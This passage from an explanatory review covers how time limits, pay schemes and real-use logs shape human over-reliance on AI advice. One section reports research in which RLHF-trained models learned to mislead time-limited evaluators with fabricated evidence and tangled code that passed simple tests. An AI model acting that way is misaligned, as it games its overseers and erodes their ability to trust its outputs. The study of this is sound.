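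Time pressure also affected the comparison between the two ways of giving advice. With timers, over-reliance was reliably higher when people saw the advice at once (59%) than when they saw it after giving a first answer (44%). Without timers, there was no reliable difference. A researcher who tested the designs only without timers might have concluded that it didn't matter which one a hospital used.

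Swaroop and colleagues also tested whether over-reliance is a stable habit. They split participants into two equal groups, one more over-reliant than the other, and people's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten. The test statistics imply that roughly two thirds of people stayed in the same group. That is fairly strong for such a rough measure, since people without timers would have seen only about three faulty recommendations in each half of the shift. However, some of the stability may come from the study design rather than the person, because participants who saw the advice with every puzzle did so in both halves of the shift.

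In the first experiment, over-reliance in the first shift predicted over-reliance in the other three only if the first shift had timers. The analysis without timers included only 41 people, so it could easily have missed a real link. Still, a company might learn little about which employees would over-rely on an AI during a rush by watching them on a quiet day.

### When in a decision the time comes

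Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, explain the effect of time through *anchoring*. People start from a number or answer they have just seen, adjust away from it, and often stop too soon. Rastogi and colleagues describe a choice between two answers with a formula for the odds that a person gives to one of them:

final odds = (odds from the case)^α × (odds from the AI's output)^β × (prior odds)^γ

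A rational person has exponents of 1, while an anchored person has a β above 1 and so gives the AI too much weight. Suppose an auditor has no prior opinion about an invoice. Its details favour "genuine" by 3 to 1, and the AI's warning favours "fraud" by 2 to 1. The rational odds of fraud are 1/3 × 2, or 2/3, so the auditor should pass the invoice. With a β of 2, the odds become 1/3 × 2², or 4/3, and the auditor rejects it.

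In one experiment, crowd workers saw the AI's prediction from the start, and those with more time were less anchored to it. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) seems to have found the opposite. The study separated the time people had before giving a first answer from the time they had afterwards to weigh the AI's suggestion. People with longer to weigh the suggestion were more likely to follow it. The effect of time before the first answer depended on whether the task was spatial reasoning or estimating a count.

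The two results are compatible if hurried people tend to keep whatever answer they already have. When people see the AI's advice first, they start with its answer, so extra time reduces reliance. When they answer before seeing the advice, they start with their own answer and need time to be persuaded to change it. This explanation is incomplete, because the timers in the alien experiment slightly increased over-reliance even among people who had answered first. But those timers covered both stages, and people may give up a rushed first answer more easily.

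*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reports that time pressure lowered accuracy, RAIR (how often people corrected a wrong first answer when the AI was right) and RSR (how often they kept a right one when the AI was wrong). The paper attributes this to stressed participants relying more on the AI, which would explain the lower RSR but should have raised RAIR. The fall in both suggests that hurried people became worse at telling good advice from bad.

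### Hours instead of seconds

People who use language models often work on a task for much longer than a minute. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, gave 40 freelance developers either one hour or four to build a small web application with any AI tools they liked. Because there was no single piece of advice to accept or reject, the researchers measured reliance as the share of work that the tools had saved. They recorded each developer's steps (n) and had GPT-5.2 estimate how many steps an average person would have needed without AI (m):

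offloading score = (m − n) / m

If a developer took 60 steps and would have needed 100, the score is 0.4. The average was 0.451 with the one-hour limit and 0.308 with the four-hour limit (p = .018). Trust ratings were almost uncorrelated with the score (−.07), but 35 of the 40 developers rated their trust at 4 or 5 out of 5, so there was little variation in trust to correlate with the score.

This is weaker evidence about time pressure than it looks. To validate their new score, Padmakumar and colleagues assumed from earlier research that a tight time limit increases reliance, then checked whether the score rose under one, so the result can't also be independent proof of that assumption. Simpler measures, such as the fraction of code that came from AI, didn't differ significantly between the groups.

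In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) had 393 Americans read seven documents about a town's polluted water and write an essay on whether the town should accept the polluter's offer. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a chatbot for all of that time, only the first third, only the last third, or none of it. Essays scored points mainly for valid arguments and for citing and judging the documents.

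| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

Zhi and colleagues conclude that starting with the chatbot helps people who are short of time and harms those who aren't. The chatbot's effect clearly depended on the time available, but the comparisons between individual groups are statistically weaker. With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start reliably outscored only those who got it late, and with 30 minutes none of the differences in essay score was significant. However, people who had the chatbot throughout the 30 minutes remembered less of the documents than people who never had it. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking differed little between groups, so a questionnaire would not have detected most of these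 effects.

A limit that researchers set for convenience can have similar effects. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links a model's claims to evidence in scholarly papers. More than half of the participants said the limit of about 20 minutes made it harder to use the interface properly, and one admitted relying on the AI more because time was short. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) warns that its own 15-minute limit may have had this effect, since people who quickly accept a plausible answer may just be managing their time.

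### Evaluators with three minutes

Time limits also matter for how developers train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns to produce outputs that people, or a program imitating their judgments, approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes wrong outputs harder to catch. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and 10 students ten minutes to judge each computer program. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

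| Task and source of the training reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers became hardly more correct, but people approved of them more often. The trained question-answering models wrote more consistent arguments and more convincing fabricated evidence. The trained programming model wrote tangled programs that passed the few simple tests evaluators had time to try.

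The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which would take 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The evaluators had three minutes. Even before RLHF, they were wrong more than 40% of the time on questions with two options, not much better than guessing. They used the full three minutes with both versions of the model. The programmers also used nearly all their time, averaging 540 seconds before RLHF and 558 after.

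The time limit was the same before and after RLHF, so it can't explain the increase in errors by itself, but it may well have made the increase larger. Before RLHF, the model often contradicted itself when it argued for a wrong answer, and a reader can notice that without opening the passage. To catch a consistent argument for a wrong answer, the reader has to check the passage, which takes much longer. Evaluators with an hour might have caught most errors of both kinds, but Wen and colleagues didn't include such a group. The benchmark's correct answers came from people who worked without a limit, so readers with enough time can evidently answer the questions.

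The experiment is also old by the standards of the field. The models had about 7 billion parameters, and their training was simple. Later experiments on hurried users, such as developers and essay writers, didn't compare models before and after RLHF, so they can't show how much of the effect would remain if evaluators had more time. Repeating the study with current models and giving half of the evaluators unlimited time would test this directly.

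### Designs that slow people down

In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues tested several cognitive forcing designs, which make people think before they accept advice. In one, people give their own answer before seeing the advice, as in a two-stage experiment, and in another they have to click to see it. According to Swaroop and colleagues, answering first reduced over-reliance in Buçinca's study, and cognitive forcing worked best for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

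With timers, participants who answered before seeing the advice took 14 seconds longer per alien than those who saw it at once, but their average score was only 0.02 higher. In an exploratory analysis of the mixture group, Swaroop and colleagues found that answering first raised over-reliant people's scores on hard puzzles from 55% to 70%, while the others did about as well without it. If that result holds up, a system could track how people use its advice and have only the over-reliant ones answer first.

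In their second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues instead gave participants more time on cases where the AI was less confident. When participants could also see the AI's confidence, they were better at rejecting wrong, low-confidence predictions, but overall performance was about the same as with other ways of dividing the time. The method also gives people the least time to catch the AI's confident mistakes, which are often the most dangerous.

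### Careless or just quick

Researchers often remove participants who answer very quickly, assuming they weren't paying attention. Swaroop and colleagues removed people who spent less than three seconds on at least three puzzles. Nobody could apply the aliens' rules that fast, so the filter probably didn't remove any skilled solvers. With other material, a filter like this could remove experts. A physics teacher, for example, may recognize a familiar wrong answer in two seconds, and removing such experts makes people look worse at detecting errors than they are.

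Filters can also remove the behaviour a study is about. A person who accepts an AI's answer after two seconds may be a careless participant, or may treat chatbots the same way at home. Padmakumar and colleagues replaced four of their original 44 developers for anomalies such as finishing in under 10 minutes, taking more than six hours or not using AI at all. Having an AI agent build the whole application would be the fastest way to finish, so these criteria could exclude the most reliant developers as well as the least. Wen and colleagues dropped 10 of their 45 original question-answering evaluators after a training phase, partly for agreeing blindly with the model. Ordinary users might therefore be easier to mislead than the evaluators who remained.

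A better filter combines speed with other evidence, such as wrong answers to questions that anyone who read the page would get right. Researchers should set the rule before they see the results and report how many people it removed from each group. A three-second cut-off will probably remove more people from a group with a countdown timer than from one without, and the remaining groups may then differ in other ways besides the timer.

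### Matching the limit to the setting

A countdown is realistic for a study of emergency medicine or air traffic control. Most people who ask a chatbot about a tenancy agreement have no countdown, but they have other things to do and can stop as soon as they are satisfied. An experiment on everyday use should therefore let people leave when they finish. Zhi and colleagues kept their unhurried group at the task for the full 30 minutes, although people in a pilot study with no time limit had taken 20 minutes on average. Some of that group may have read documents they would have skipped at home.

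That pilot was still good practice, because a ten-minute limit means little unless readers know how long the task normally takes. A study should report the limit, whether it was enforced or only recommended, how much time people used, and how many were still working when it ran out. If most were, the results describe what people can check in that time and may greatly underestimate what they could find with more. The study should also report how long the explanation was and when people saw the advice, since both affect how much they could check. If participants were paid, researchers should say whether finishing sooner meant earning more per hour, because that can rush people as much as a time limit does.

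## Pay and stakes in trust studies

Lee and See's definition of trust includes vulnerability, but a crowd worker who accepts a wrong answer from an AI usually loses a few cents or nothing. Suppose two people agree with an AI that a mushroom is edible, one in a survey that pays a flat fee and the other just before cooking the mushroom. Only the second person has shown much trust, even though both gave the same answer.

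Researchers can't ask participants to eat a mushroom that an AI has labelled edible, so many pay performance bonuses instead. A bonus gives people a reason to care which answer is right, and a penalty means they lose money for mistakes. But the sums are small, and any loss usually comes out of money the experimenter has just promised. Pay also can't reproduce a doctor's responsibility for a patient, or the damage to a lawyer's reputation after citing a case that doesn't exist.

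### What researchers pay

Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 papers in which crowd workers made decisions with an AI. Of the 88 that described the components of pay, 47 had both base pay and a bonus. The review also lists 41 papers with base pay only and 5 with a bonus only, which would bring the total to 93. However, its overall counts of 83 papers with base pay and 52 with a bonus imply that 36, not 41, had base pay only, which would bring the total to 88.

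Most bonuses depended on performance, usually accuracy. Some researchers paid for each correct answer, while others paid a lump sum to anyone who passed a threshold, such as 65% correct. A few also deducted money for mistakes. One experiment paid 5 cents for a correct final prediction and deducted 2 cents for an incorrect one. Researchers rarely explained how they had chosen these amounts, and only 12 of the 97 papers discussed how incentives might have affected the results.

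Kaur and colleagues propose a five-step framework for choosing incentives. Researchers decide what the pay is meant to achieve, set a fair base rate, and then design any bonus, including its size, the performance it rewards and how performance is converted into money. Afterwards they ask participants whether the pay felt fair and motivating, and consider how it may have affected the results. A reporting template covers the purpose of the scheme, the base rate and the reasons for it, the maximum bonus, the payment rule, and the average and median amounts paid.

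The framework is sensible, but Kaur and colleagues illustrated it with two published studies and did not test whether it improves data. The template may be the more useful part, because two experiments with the same maximum bonus can reward very different behaviour.

### When checking is worth the effort

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that over-reliance is often a choice. People weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they would gain, and accept the answer if checking isn't worth it.

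Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express a similar idea as a formula. It describes someone who earns a reward for a correct answer, pays a penalty for a wrong one, and can either accept the AI's answer or work the problem out. Working it out is worthwhile if:

(own chance of being right − AI's chance of being right) × (reward + penalty) > cost of effort

Suppose a study pays 6 pence for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, and a participant would pay a penny to avoid working out the problem. Alone, the participant is right 80% of the time, while the AI is right 65% of the time. Working out the problem earns the participant an extra 0.15 × 6 = 0.9 pence on average, which is less than the penny they would pay to avoid it, so they accept the AI's answer even though they know their own would be more likely to be right.

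Holstein and colleagues call this a misalignment of incentives. It is a problem for an employer who values a correct answer at more than 6 pence, but the person is acting rationally. The same formula applies to checking an explanation if "own chance of being right" means the person's chance after checking.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some groups also saw the AI's path to that exit, which crossed a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

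In the experiment on difficulty, a highlighted path reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but not in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. The theory predicts no reduction in the smallest mazes, because people can solve them about as easily as they can check a path. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected the path to help in the medium mazes too, and suggest that these weren't hard enough.

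When the AI gave its path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people over-relied on it more than they did with a highlighted path, and about as much as they did with no explanation. In an exploratory test, the display turned the path blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody accepted a wrong answer in that version, although only 15 people saw it.

In the fourth experiment, 114 people each solved large mazes for a bonus of $0.01 per correct answer in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other. They over-relied less at the higher rate, but the estimated effect of the bonus was 0.93, compared with 2.47 for the highlighted path, apparently on a log-odds scale. Making the answer easier to check therefore seems to have reduced over-reliance more than multiplying the bonus by 50.

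The experiment had no flat-pay group, so it can't show whether 50 cents made people try harder or one cent made them try less. Everyone also experienced both rates, which probably made the difference more noticeable than if each person had experienced only one.

In the last experiment, 76 people chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving one with an explanation for less. A program adjusted the lower offer after each choice to find how much pay people would give up for an explanation. They gave up about 19 credits (roughly 2 cents) more for a highlighted path than for written directions. The exact amounts are doubtful because, under the published formula, someone who accepts 50 credits and then 25 is next offered 37.5, although the offer should be below 25.

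### What 13 cents can buy

Palod and colleagues paid participants $3 for about 20 minutes, plus $0.25 for each correct judgment on eight exam problems. They added the bonus because people with nothing at stake might accept or reject every answer without reading the explanation. Participants who saw only the AI's answer judged 53.8% of the problems correctly, compared with 60.4% for those who also saw the reasoning trace. In money, that improvement is worth:

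8 × $0.25 × (0.604 − 0.538) = $0.13

The base pay comes to 15 cents a minute. Someone who values their time at that rate would spend less than an extra minute across all eight problems to earn another 13 cents, but reading eight full traces almost certainly takes longer. A person who guessed every time would expect to earn $1 of the possible $2.

The calculation probably understates how much reason participants had to read. A careful reader may gain more than the average participant did, and nobody in the study could know in advance how much they would gain by reading. Many people also like to be right, or feel they owe the researcher an honest effort. But the money alone gave them little reason to finish a long trace, so the study may partly measure how much checking people will do for a few cents.

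### How the bonus rule sets response bias

Palod and colleagues paid the same amount for accepting a right answer as for rejecting a wrong one. Outside the laboratory, the two mistakes often have different costs. Let A be the cost of accepting a wrong answer and R the cost of rejecting a right one. If p is the probability that the answer is right, accepting it is the better bet when:

p > A / (A + R)

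If accepting a wrong answer costs as much as rejecting a right one, people should accept any answer that is more likely right than wrong. If it costs three times as much, they should accept only answers with at least a 75% chance of being right.

The effect on an experiment can be large. Ana, the hypothetical reader from the discussion of error detection, has a d-prime of 1. Suppose half the answers she sees are wrong and she responds perfectly to the payment rule:

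| Payment rule | Accepts correct answers | Accepts wrong answers | Verdicts right | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes cost the same | 69% | 31% | 69% | 0 |
| Accepting a wrong answer costs three times as much | 27% | 5% | 61% | 1.10 |
| Rejecting a right answer costs three times as much | 95% | 73% | 61% | −1.10 |

Ana tells right answers from wrong ones equally well in every row. Yet one researcher could conclude that she is too sceptical of AI and another that she believes nearly anything, only because they paid her differently. Real participants may adjust less than Ana does, but the payment rule will push them in the same direction.

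Equal payoffs don't guarantee unbiased judgments either. If only one answer in ten is wrong, Ana earns the largest bonus for overall accuracy by accepting almost all the right answers and about 96% of the wrong ones, so the bonus rewards her for hardly checking.

Threshold bonuses can also reward people for doing less work. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, raters who checked factual claims could earn a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% right. A rater who is right 70% of the time would have about a 42% chance of reaching the threshold after six ratings, but only about 16% after 30.

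A lump-sum bonus for passing 80% accuracy didn't clearly make raters more accurate. On the claims the AI was least sure about, unassisted raters were 67.3% accurate without the bonus and 68.9% with it. Raters who saw search results and selected evidence were 73.3% accurate without the bonus and 72.4% with it. The bonus also didn't stop raters from over-relying on the AI's reasoning and judgments. *Human-AI Complementarity* contrasts this with the maze results, but the maze participants were offered 50 cents for every correct maze, which is a very different incentive from a lump sum.

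### Paying for honest confidence

Researchers who ask how confident people are need a different kind of payment. A *proper scoring rule* is one under which people maximize their expected pay by reporting the probability they actually believe. A common example uses the Brier score:

payment = 1 − (reported probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Someone who is 70% sure and reports 70% can expect 0.79 of the maximum payment. If they report 100% instead, their expected payment falls to 0.70 of the maximum.

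*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) based its bonus on an improper scoring rule. Participants answered on a scale from −1 to 1, where the sign gave their answer and the distance from zero gave their confidence. They gained points equal to that distance if they were right and lost as many if they were wrong. An average score below 0.3 earned no bonus, and higher scores earned up to 30%.

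If 0 means "no idea" and 1 means "certain", someone who is 70% sure of an answer would honestly report a confidence of 0.4. Their expected score would then be (0.7 × 0.4) − (0.3 × 0.4), or 0.16. If they claimed to be certain, it would rise to 0.4. Someone who was 70% sure of every answer could therefore expect to score below the cut-off by reporting honestly and well above it by always claiming certainty.

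Participants answered both before and after receiving advice, so exaggerating their confidence could also hide the effect of the advice. Someone who already claims to be certain can't report more confidence when an adviser agrees. Many participants may not have noticed that they could earn more by exaggerating, but a proper scoring rule would have removed the incentive.

Researchers who pay participants by a proper scoring rule still need to explain the rule. Kaur and colleagues describe one study that paid people by the Brier score and asked about the payment rule in its comprehension test. Without such a test, people may think they'll earn more by overstating their confidence.

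### Paying people not to guess

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) studied whether money makes people more willing to admit ignorance. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in a cartoon. They could always decline to answer. The AI advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that nearly always got these questions wrong.

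The last three experiments also varied the stakes. In the groups with stakes, a correct answer earned $0.10, a wrong answer cost $0.10 and declining to answer earned nothing. Participants in Studies 2 and 3 could request the AI's advice, while in Study 4 it appeared automatically. In each cell, the first figure is without stakes and the second with them:

| Study and AI advice | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
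|---|---|---|
| 2: No advice | 17% → 21% | 28% → 33% |
| 2: Advice on request | 1% → 2% | 10% → 17% |
| 3: No advice | 32% → 41% | 28% → 27% |
| 3: Advice on request | 2% → 8% | 11% → 16% |
| 4: No advice | 35% → 39% | 27% → 27% |
| 4: Automatic advice | 1% → 7% | 7% → 14% |

Stakes made people with access to the AI more accurate in all three studies. They also requested advice less often: in Study 3, on an average of 4.53 of the six questions when there were stakes, compared with 5.27 when there were none. But the stakes were far too weak to undo the effect of having an AI. At the rates in Study 3, people with the AI would lose about 36 cents over six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without it.

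Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that stakes would have a smaller effect on how often people declined when an AI was available. They found no such interaction and concluded that AI access and stakes acted largely independently. That is true in percentage points, since stakes in Study 3 raised the rate of declining by 6 points with the AI and 9 without it. In relative terms, however, the rate quadrupled with the AI and rose by about a quarter without it.

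Reminding people of the payment rule may also matter. In Study 2, which mentioned the rule only at the start, stakes had no significant effect on whether people declined to answer. Study 3 repeated the rule before every question, and the effect appeared. But Study 3 also stopped asking people how confident they were, so the reminders may not fully explain the difference.

Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments show convincingly that AI advice makes people stop saying "I don't know", but they don't show that people were foolish to do so. The researchers argue that deferring to the advice can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. This judges participants by how the advice turned out, when most of them had no way to know that the questions were chosen to defeat the model. Someone whose chatbot is usually right could reasonably expect it to know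 the colour of a turtle, and several newer models often answered all but the hardest of the six questions correctly.

### Paying people to think for themselves

Holstein and colleagues tried paying directly for independent work. They gave 180 people five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants saw an AI's answer and its confidence, then accepted it or chose to identify the image themselves.

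One group earned £0.06 for every correct answer. A second earned £0.03, plus another £0.03 if they had solved the image themselves. A third also earned £0.03, but got a bonus of £0.06 for solving an image correctly only where the AI's confidence was low. The maximum payment was £1.80 in every group. The last column of this table multiplies accuracy by the number of images completed, so it is approximate:

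| Bonus for solving the image | Accepted AI's answer without solving | Accuracy | Images completed | Correct answers (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 | 16.3 |
| On every image | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 | 17.0 |
| Only where the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 | 15.4 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer outright. Part of this drop came from participants who chose to solve an image but then entered the answer the AI had just shown them, which let them collect the bonus. The rate of choosing to solve but giving the AI's answer was 17.3% with no bonus, 45.4% with a bonus on every image and 31.8% with the targeted bonus. Some of these people must have reached the same answer independently, but several said they had copied the AI's answer for the money.

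Holstein and colleagues conclude that the targeted bonus improved performance and the general bonus harmed it, but the evidence is much weaker than they suggest. The targeted bonus raised accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations, which with 60 people in each group would normally give a t-statistic of about 0.5. They report 5.04, probably because they treated statistical weights as extra participants. The targeted group also completed the fewest images and so gave the fewest correct answers. The large drop in acceptance doesn't depend on the weighting problem.

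### Higher stakes, more over-reliance

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) found that higher stakes may even increase over-reliance. Participants diagnosed an invented bone disease from 40 "X-rays" of creatures made of blocks, first alone and then with an AI that was right on 28 of them. The analysis included 52 people.

Johnson told the low-stakes group that the disease was mild and promised a bonus of £1.50, which would shrink if accuracy fell below 75%. Johnson told the high-stakes group that the disease was life-threatening and its treatment invasive, and promised a bonus of £4.50, which would shrink if accuracy fell below 90%.

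When they had the AI's help, people in the high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis but accepted more of the AI's wrong answers. If their first answer was correct and the AI's advice was wrong, they kept their answer 33% of the time, compared with 42% in the low-stakes group (p = .054). Median trust in the AI was 3.38 in both groups. Johnson suggests that people who couldn't verify their own judgment under pressure may have deferred to the AI.

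The payment rule makes this more surprising. Someone who always copied the AI would have been 70% accurate, and would have kept part of the bonus in the low-stakes group but lost all of it in the high-stakes group. If participants had known the AI's accuracy and responded only to the money, the high-stakes group should have copied it less.

The sample was small, however, and the results are fragile. Decision times differed by 0.44 standard deviations, which would usually not be statistically significant with groups of 24 and 28. The groups also didn't differ in how important they considered the diagnoses. Nearly everyone may have taken the task seriously from the start, which would have limited the manipulation's effect.

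The formula for effort offers one way to reconcile these experiments. A larger reward multiplies the benefit of checking, so it gives people no extra reason to check if checking doesn't make them more likely to be right. People who look harder at a highlighted path will notice if it crosses a wall, but someone who looks longer at an ambiguous X-ray may only become less sure of their own answer. The maze experiment on bonuses already includes groups with and without a highlighted path, but its hypotheses treated the bonus and the explanation separately. A direct test would measure whether extra money helps more when the explanation is easy to check.

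### Real money and imagined patients

Johnson's experiment changed the money and the story together, so it can't show which mattered. The money was also never at risk, since everyone received the full £4.50, and Johnson explained the deception afterwards. Participants' beliefs during the task matter more than what they were eventually paid, but experienced crowd workers may doubt a promised bonus, particularly if they have been deceived this way before.

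In contrast, the maze solvers and image classifiers had real money at stake, without any story about a patient. The experiment on treating aliens gave participants a story about patients, but nobody could come to harm. A description can remind people to be careful or help them see which mistake is worse, but it can't make them vulnerable in the way Lee and See's definition requires, except perhaps to embarrassment.

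An experiment could separate the effects of pay and story by giving some people a larger bonus, some a more serious story, some both and some neither. It should keep the accuracy target the same in every group. Small differences in money may not be enough, since one study that Kaur and colleagues cite found that the amount at stake did not affect laypeople's trust in a model, though it tested only a limited range.

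### Whether bonuses create artificial behaviour

One objection to bonuses is that they produce checking that wouldn't happen in ordinary use, where people aren't paid for noticing a chatbot's mistakes. Kaur and colleagues discuss a version of this problem in a trip-planning study that paid £0.20 for each accurate response. They considered paying more for correct answers when the AI was wrong, to discourage people from following it blindly. They decided against it because the study was meant to measure how people rely on AI, and the bonus would have encouraged the behaviour being measured.

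The argument against paying participants to disagree with an AI is a good one, but it is weaker against paying them for being right, because ordinary users often have something to lose. A tenant who accepts bad advice about a deposit could lose hundreds of pounds, while a study participant on a flat fee would lose nothing by accepting it. A flat fee also rewards participants for finishing quickly. Still, it may be the closer match for someone settling an idle argument about a film.

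Researchers can answer much of the objection by varying the pay. If an explanation helps people catch errors both for a flat fee and for 50 cents an answer, the bonus probably didn't create the effect. If it helps only at 50 cents, it may still be useful to the tenant, but a company shouldn't expect it to protect people who are only mildly curious. Researchers who can afford only one payment rule could pay for correct final decisions and penalize the two kinds of mistake roughly in proportion to the harm each would cause users.

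## Surveys and records of everyday use

Most of the experiments described so far gave people problems they hadn't chosen, often with an AI that was wrong half the time. At home, people ask their own questions, can open another tab and can stop reading whenever they like. *Ecological validity* is the degree to which experimental results hold in ordinary settings. To assess it, researchers can study records of real conversations or survey many people about the tools they use.

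### Questioning a chatbot unprompted

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges from 98,007 chatbot conversations, where an exchange is a chatbot's answer followed by the user's next message. Some conversations came from ShareChat, a collection that users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity had made public. The rest came from WildChat, whose users had agreed to share their ChatGPT conversations. Nobody had asked these people to look for errors, so their messages show how often users question an AI of their own accord.

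A language model sorted the users' messages into four categories:

- *Checking*: the user asks for evidence or confirmation ("What is your source?") without offering another answer.
- *Challenging*: the user disputes the answer or proposes a correction.
- *Accepting*: the user carries on without visibly questioning the answer.
- *Not qualifying*: the chatbot made no checkable claim, or the user didn't respond to it.

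Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the 368,644 qualifying exchanges. The rate was 30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat. ShareChat's rate may be higher because people are more inclined to share conversations in which the chatbot made a funny mistake, but the two collections also cover different chatbots and countries.

The 28.7% rate of questioning is approximate. One person reviewed a sample of the labels and agreed with 92% of the challenges and 89% of the checks, but only 81% of the acceptances. Biswas and Lin don't report what the other 19% were. If all of them were checks or challenges, the true rate would be about 40%.

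Conversations also varied widely around the average. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five qualifying exchanges, users questioned 71% or more of the answers. This group included 14.0% of conversations that began with a request for technical help, compared with 5.2% of those that began with a request for writing. This may be because users see faulty code fail when they run it, but find little to dispute in a dull paragraph.

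The results for reasoning traces conflict. In ShareChat, the odds that a user would challenge an answer instead of accepting it were 50% higher when the record included a trace, after adjustment for topic, answer length and other factors. In WildChat, they were 14% lower. The ShareChat result may arise because traces expose mistakes that readers can object to, or because people choose reasoning models for harder problems, on which models make more mistakes. Traces were not assigned at random, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations, and neither explains the WildChat result.

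Many answers sounded well sourced but gave users little to verify. Biswas and Lin detected references to research, experts or other authorities in 31.9% of the answers, but web addresses in only 1.33%. The gap is large even though the saved records may omit some links that users saw on screen, and a small check found that about a third of the detected references to authorities were false positives.

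### What a transcript leaves out

A chat transcript may not show whether a user checked an answer elsewhere. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how much notice he must give his landlord, doubts the answer, confirms it on a government website and then types his next question. In the transcript, he appears to have simply accepted the answer, just as he would if he had believed a wrong one without thinking. If he had typed "Are you sure?", he would appear to have checked the answer, although he would only have asked the same system again.

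Biswas and Lin also had to leave out any answer that received no reply, which usually includes the last one in a conversation. If every conversation they analysed ended with such an answer, about one answer in six is missing. People probably acted on some of these answers, and others may have been so bad that people gave up. The transcript stops before the tenant gives notice, so it can't show whether the chatbot influenced that decision.

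### An experiment on AI search

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 4,927 Americans in spring 2024. Participants read answers generated by Google's AI search feature for nine queries on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. After each answer, they rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy it was. The average of these ratings, with bias reversed, gave a trust score from 1 to 7.

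Li and Aral randomly divided participants into six groups. One group saw the AI's answers alone, and another saw the same text presented as an ordinary search result. A third also saw clickable links to references. A fourth first read a general explanation of how Google's AI search works, including its advantages and limitations, which had no clear effect on trust (−0.01 points). This result isn't evidence about reasoning traces, because the explanation gave no reasons for any particular answer. A fifth group saw uncertain statements highlighted, which lowered trust by 0.16 points, and the sixth saw the percentage of users who had supposedly found the information helpful.

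Links raised trust by 0.09 points. To test whether the quality of the links mattered, Li and Aral made alternative versions of seven answers, replacing one link in each with a broken or irrelevant one. Each participant in the links group saw three of these versions. Trust was 0.02 points lower with a bad link, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Li and Aral conclude that links increase trust even when they are invalid. The evidence supports this, but the increase is less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Participants could have noticed an invalid link only by opening it. The links group made about one extra click for every three answers, so most participants probably never opened an invalid link. Invalid links also didn't make the answers less accurate, since the text stayed the same.

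The result for one query is better evidence that links can increase trust in a wrong answer. Google's AI was asked how to fight inflation, but some of the measures it gave, such as higher government spending and lower taxes, are used against deflation. It cited an article about deflation. Links significantly increased trust in this answer, but they didn't significantly increase trust in the answer about vaccines, which was also inaccurate.

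Li and Aral also report that people who trusted the AI's answers more clicked more and spent less time on each page, but trust explained only about 0.1% of the variation in either measure. The clicks included those on the rating questions, and most groups had no reference links to open, so the result doesn't show that people with more trust in the answers looked at more sources.

### Broad samples and real use

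Li and Aral recruited a sample that matched American adults fairly closely in age, gender and ethnicity, although only 8.9% of participants were 65 or older, compared with 22.0% of adults. A broad sample makes it safer to apply the results more widely, but it doesn't make the task more realistic. Participants received a flat $2.40, didn't choose the topics and had to rate every answer. People in the conversation logs chose their own questions and may have had something at stake, but they were an unrepresentative group, and no researcher varied the answers they saw.

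The two studies seem to disagree about links. In the experiment, links slightly increased trust. In the logs, users questioned answers more when they included web addresses. The odds of checking an answer instead of accepting it were 1.73 times as high, and the odds of challenging it were 1.86 times as high. This is probably because people who already doubt a chatbot ask it for sources, so links appear more often in their conversations. Random assignment removes this problem, so the experiment is better evidence of how links affect people's attitudes. However, it can't show how often people in ordinary life doubt an answer enough to ask for a link.

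### What developers report

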